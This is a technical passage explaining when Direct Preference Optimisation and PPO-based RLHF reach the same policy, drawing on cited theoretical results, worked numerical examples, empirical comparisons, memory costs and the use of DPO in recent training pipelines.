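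Fresh labels can also be nearly useless if they compare the wrong responses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves this for a simple case with three possible responses, A, B and C, where A has a reward of 1 and the others 0. An existing method favours responses that might be much better than a fixed reference response, which here is A. Until it tries A, its data cannot rule out that B and C are far better, so it keeps sampling those two. Its labels compare B with C and give no information about A.

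Li and Yan show that, with at least 16% probability, the policy remains clearly worse than the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as β shrinks. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Always comparing the policy's response with one from the reference model can also fail, because an improved policy wins nearly every time and the labels become predictable. To fix this, they compare a response from the latest policy with one from the version just before it. Their guarantee covers only a short list of possible responses and no prompts, a much simpler setting than a language model's.

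## Whether DPO is equivalent to RLHF

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a way to solve "the standard RLHF problem" with a simple classification loss. Many readers take this to mean that DPO is RLHF without the reinforcement learning, and that both methods end at the same policy. That conclusion follows from four premises:

1. People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
2. The language model can represent the best policy.
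3. The labelled pairs cover the responses that the policy might give.
4. Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

If all four hold, RLHF's reward model matches the true reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, and PPO then finds the best policy for that reward. DPO's implicit reward also matches the true reward, and only the best policy has that implicit reward, so DPO finds the same policy. But *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalence "folklore", because it requires the implicit reward to be right for every possible response. Supervised learning can at best make it right on average for responses like those in the dataset.

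### Preferences that follow Bradley-Terry

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy when the Bradley-Terry model holds. They add that the policies also match in other cases, which makes sense because both methods fit the same formula to the same labels. For example, suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Given equal numbers of each comparison, a reward model and DPO would both score the three responses equally, so both would miss the cycle in the preferences.

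DPO and RLHF differ when labels are unanimous. If A is always preferred to B, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best with an infinite gap between their rewards. The best policy then never produces B, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect. Unanimous labels are common in small samples. If people prefer A 80% of the time and a dataset has three labels for the pair, all three favour A about half the time. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair is unanimous.

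A reward model in RLHF would also need an infinite gap to fit the data perfectly, but it never reaches one because developers regularise it and it underfits. If the gap stops at 3, with β = 1 and a reference model that writes A and B equally often, the best policy still writes B 5% of the time. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps RLHF's policy near the reference model, and that DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model.

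Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability of beating a response drawn from a fixed distribution. That probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has something to balance. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the loss for one stored pair as

loss = (log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)) − 1/(2τ))²

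where τ sets the price of drift, as β does in DPO. With τ = 0.1, training aims for a difference of 5 between the two log-ratios. A policy that has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 4 and lowered the rejected one's by 6 has overshot to 10, and IPO pulls it back, while DPO would keep widening the difference. If A always beats B and τ is 1, IPO's best policy writes A 62% of the time, compared with 100% for DPO's.

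IPO does not restore the equivalence with RLHF because it optimizes a different objective. Azar and colleagues tested it only on small artificial problems. Later researchers have built on IPO. For example, *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) adds constraints to the objective.

### A model that can represent the best policy

DPO's derivation assumes the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. But a real language model has a limited number of weights, and changing one response's probability changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that under this limit, DPO finds the closest fit to the true reward among the rewards its policy can express. Which fit is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the dataset.

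Their example has three responses and a policy with a single adjustable weight. Raising the weight makes B more likely and A less likely by the same factor, relative to C. The true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the policy starts by writing each a third of the time. These are the results with β = 1 and unlimited labels:

| Training | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
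| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs compare B with C | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs compare A with B | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the second row, the labels correctly rank B above C. The only way to fit them is to raise the weight, which makes A, the best response, rarer and leaves the policy worse than before training. Gopalan and colleagues' result requires only that a large majority of pairs be like this. RLHF with an accurate reward model avoids the problem because it computes the policy's average reward over all responses, which accounts for the reward lost when A becomes rarer.

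A language model may be this constrained even with billions of weights. In experiments by Zhang, Zhou and Cai, an implicit reward model memorised even random labels, but fitting the labels in a dataset is much easier than expressing the right reward for every response to every prompt. The labels also barely cover the response in the earlier example.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number for each response in a preference pair. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing the rest. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions on the MMLU-Pro knowledge benchmark correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 25.4% before training. Some of this large gain might come from the extra numbers absorbing noise in the labels.

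RLHF has a capacity problem of its own, because a reward model can be too weak as well. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method does better with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
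| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

When neither the reward model nor the policy is expressive enough, but both can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO again perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. Online DPO doesn't generally help when only the policy is not expressive enough.

They tested this with GPT-2-large, using another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. When they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, DPO did better. The models were small and the handicaps were deliberate, but the results went in the predicted directions.

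Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's handicap is more common in practice. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so the policy must learn how promising each opening is. Swamy and colleagues similarly argue that judging a response is simpler than writing one.

The same difference matters when labels are scarce. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token responses, where only k of d features affect the reward. With n labelled pairs, a reward model designed to find a few important features has an error of order k · log(d)/n, while DPO's is of order d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. In a test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, reward models ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward, and the advantage grew as the number of pairs fell.

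### Data that cover the possible responses

DPO's loss contains only the responses in the dataset, so it can leave the probability of everything else undetermined. Suppose a dataset compares only A with B, judges prefer A 73% of the time, and β is 1. The reference model also writes a third response, C, 1% of the time, and nobody has ever judged it. These two policies have exactly the same DPO loss:

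| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| Policy 2 | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | 3.8 |

Both policies make A 2.7 times as likely as B, which is all the labels require. But Policy 2 writes C, the unseen response, 90% of the time, and C could be of any quality. PPO calculates the KL penalty on responses that the policy itself writes, so it would reject Policy 2 unless the reward model scored C more than six points above A.

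*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. The reference model writes A half the time, B half the time and never C, and A is always preferred to B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimises DPO's loss, while PPO's best policy always writes A. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach at its optimum also minimises DPO's loss, but not the reverse, so minimising DPO's loss does not guarantee the RLHF solution.

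Song and colleagues generalize this to a result about coverage. A dataset covers a policy well if the policy is never much more likely to write a response than the model that produced the data. C_max is the largest ratio between those two probabilities. If the learned reward has an average squared error of ε on the data, the policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to C_max · √ε. The bound has this form for both methods, but C_max must be small for every possible policy in DPO and only for policies near the reference model in RLHF, because the KL penalty and a bounded reward keep the RLHF policy there.

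These proofs show that bad policies with a low loss exist, but not that training finds them. Gopalan and colleagues raise this point about Song's counterexample. Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that it can, from a small artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

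Likelihood displacement can be useful when what the model learns from the pairs carries over to unseen responses. Song and colleagues built a task with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, and labelled comparisons among only 50 of them, which did not include the best response. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely. In another task, where responses shared no features, DPO moved probability to unseen responses without any information about their quality.

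Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) as a remedy. It runs DPO on the stored pairs, but at each step it also samples new responses from the current policy to calculate a KL penalty. No person or model judges these new responses. With Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's output to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and the KL divergence was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. PPO still did better in earlier work with a similar set-up, so DPO's lack of a penalty on new responses explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

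Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, are less confident in RLHF's protection. They point out that RLHF and DPO both treat an estimated reward as if it were the true one. If two responses have almost equal estimated rewards but the evidence for the higher one is much weaker, both methods still favour the higher-scoring response, whereas a cautious method would choose the other.

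Earlier cautious versions of DPO assume developers know how likely each response was under the model that wrote it, or have a good substitute for that model. This is a problem for UltraFeedback because some of its responses came from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Barla and colleagues instead train several policies on separate parts of the dataset and combine them by taking the lowest probability any of them gives a response, with some adjustment, so a response needs support from all of them. Their guarantee covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, but they also report improvements over DPO on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

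### Training that reaches the minimum

When every pair has one label, DPO's loss has no minimum, and developers stop training before the policy drifts too far. The policy they get depends on when they stop. Barla and colleagues warn that the loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide for choosing that point, because it is a weak measure of the quality of the model's writing.

PPO often misses its optimum too. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems. The supervised model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A basic PPO run lowered this to 18.0%, and a researcher who tested only that version would have concluded that PPO was harmful. Normalising the reward signal brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%.

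This may explain why DPO beat PPO in the film-review experiment. Poor optimisation by PPO is a more likely reason than the weak reward model that Shi and colleagues blame. A weak reward model cannot explain why DPO also beat the version of PPO that received the sentiment classifier's true scores.

### DPO against PPO on the same labels

Two studies from 2024 compared the methods directly, using models that are now old. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO's lead was narrower, at 36% to 28%.

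On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, the safety gap between PPO and DPO depended heavily on how the model and data were prepared. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO's responses were safe 99.5% of the time and DPO's 55.4%. First fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs whose two responses had the same safety rating raised it to 95.8%, and iterative DPO reached 99.9%. This fits the coverage argument, because DPO improved as its data came closer to what the policy would write. DPO's final responses were still less helpful than PPO's.

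PPO's advantage was largest in programming, where test cases replaced human labels. On CodeContests, the supervised model solved 15.2% of problems when it could submit 10 of 1,000 attempts. PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect solutions lowered it to zero, and the model produced many meaningless snippets. The zero may reflect this training run more than DPO in general, but iterative DPO also scored only 3.2%.

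Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, offer a broader comparison. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on five datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. PPO's reward model learned from exactly the pairs that DPO used, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset. The scores are averages over six categories of benchmarks:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
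| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

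Newer comparisons tend to use algorithms other than PPO. In the 2025 experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, GRPO clearly beat offline DPO but had no consistent lead over online DPO. This suggests that much of PPO's advantage in the older studies came from training on newly generated responses, which offline DPO doesn't do, though the reward model may also have contributed.

### Cost, memory and unlabelled prompts

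PPO has a small lead over DPO, but it needs more memory. A standard PPO run holds four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. It trains the policy and the value function. DPO needs the policy and the reference model, or only the policy if developers store the reference model's probabilities in advance. For models with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the weights alone take 56 GB with PPO and 28 GB with DPO, or 14 GB if DPO runs without the reference model in memory. Both methods need further memory for gradients and optimiser state.

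GRPO narrows the difference in memory use by dropping the value function, and an answer checker can replace the reward model. The policy still has to generate responses during training, though, which is slow. HyPO also has this slow step, although it uses neither a reward model nor a value function.

PPO can learn from prompts that have no labels, so developers can add prompts without paying for more judgements, whereas standard DPO needs a labelled pair for every prompt. The benefit seems to be narrow, however. Ivison and colleagues found that extra prompts helped when they resembled the target task, such as mathematics, but had little or no effect on overall performance. Similarly, increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, with both versions trained on UltraFeedback, raised the score on school mathematics problems from 53 to 58 but the overall average only from 62.2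 to 62.8.

### Whether DPO counts as RLHF

Researchers use "RLHF" for both a problem and a procedure. The problem is to find a policy that people prefer, without letting it drift too far from the reference model. The procedure is to fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues use the term in both senses when they say that DPO solves the RLHF problem but contrast it with "RLHF methods", which fit a reward and then optimise it.

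Others use "RLHF" in one sense or the other. Xu and colleagues divide RLHF into "reward-based" methods, such as PPO, and "reward-free" ones, such as DPO. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers DPO. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this wider usage but reserve the name for the two-stage procedure, as Song and colleagues do. Ivison and colleagues mostly avoid the term and write "learning from preference feedback", because the feedback does not always come from humans and the training does not always use reinforcement learning. They also describe DPO as offline reinforcement learning, as Zhou and colleagues do.

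The narrow usage of "RLHF", which excludes DPO, is clearer when discussing how training works, because the two procedures can produce different policies. The wide usage, which includes DPO, is reasonable when discussing where the preference judgements come from, but only if people supplied them. DPO on UltraFeedback uses neither human labels nor reinforcement learning in the usual sense, so calling it RLHF is misleading.

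### Human feedback during an RLHF run

People often explain the difference between RLHF and DPO by saying that only RLHF collects human feedback during training. This is true of RLHF projects that keep collecting labels, such as those of Christiano et al. and Ziegler et al.

A standard PPO run and a standard DPO run can start from the same set of human judgements and finish without collecting any more. Song and colleagues describe the usual PPO procedure as fitting the reward model to a fixed offline dataset, and Rafailov and colleagues also assume a static set of comparisons.

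The confusion may come from the word "feedback". During PPO, the policy receives feedback on every response it generates, but from the reward model rather than from people.

Developers can also collect human feedback repeatedly when they use DPO. Meta trained Llama 3 with new human annotations in every round, so the model learned from more recent feedback than a policy trained with PPO against a fixed reward model would.

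### DPO in pipelines from 2025 and 2026

Developers often use DPO alongside reinforcement learning instead of choosing between them. The published recipes place it at different points:

| Model | DPO's place in training | What ordered the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct (2025) | After supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning | Model size for about half, GPT-4.1 for most of the rest |
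| Ministral 3 reasoning models (2026) | Last, after supervised fine-tuning and GRPO | A pairwise reward model, during the run |
| OffSeeker (2026) | After supervised fine-tuning, in place of reinforcement learning | An AI evaluator |
| Instella-MoE (2026) | After supervised fine-tuning | Model size |
| Thomson (2026) | First to change values, later to build skills | Experts' rewrites, AI judges and fixed rules |

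Some developers leave DPO out, as the HelpSteer3-Preference team did.

Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model for the best results. Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI, where several of them worked, still used DPO for Tülu 3, and it kept a DPO stage in OLMo 3. If DPO and reinforcement learning were fully equivalent, running one after the other on the same preferences would achieve little. Using both makes more sense when they learn from different signals, such as preference pairs for general quality and an answer checker for mathematics.
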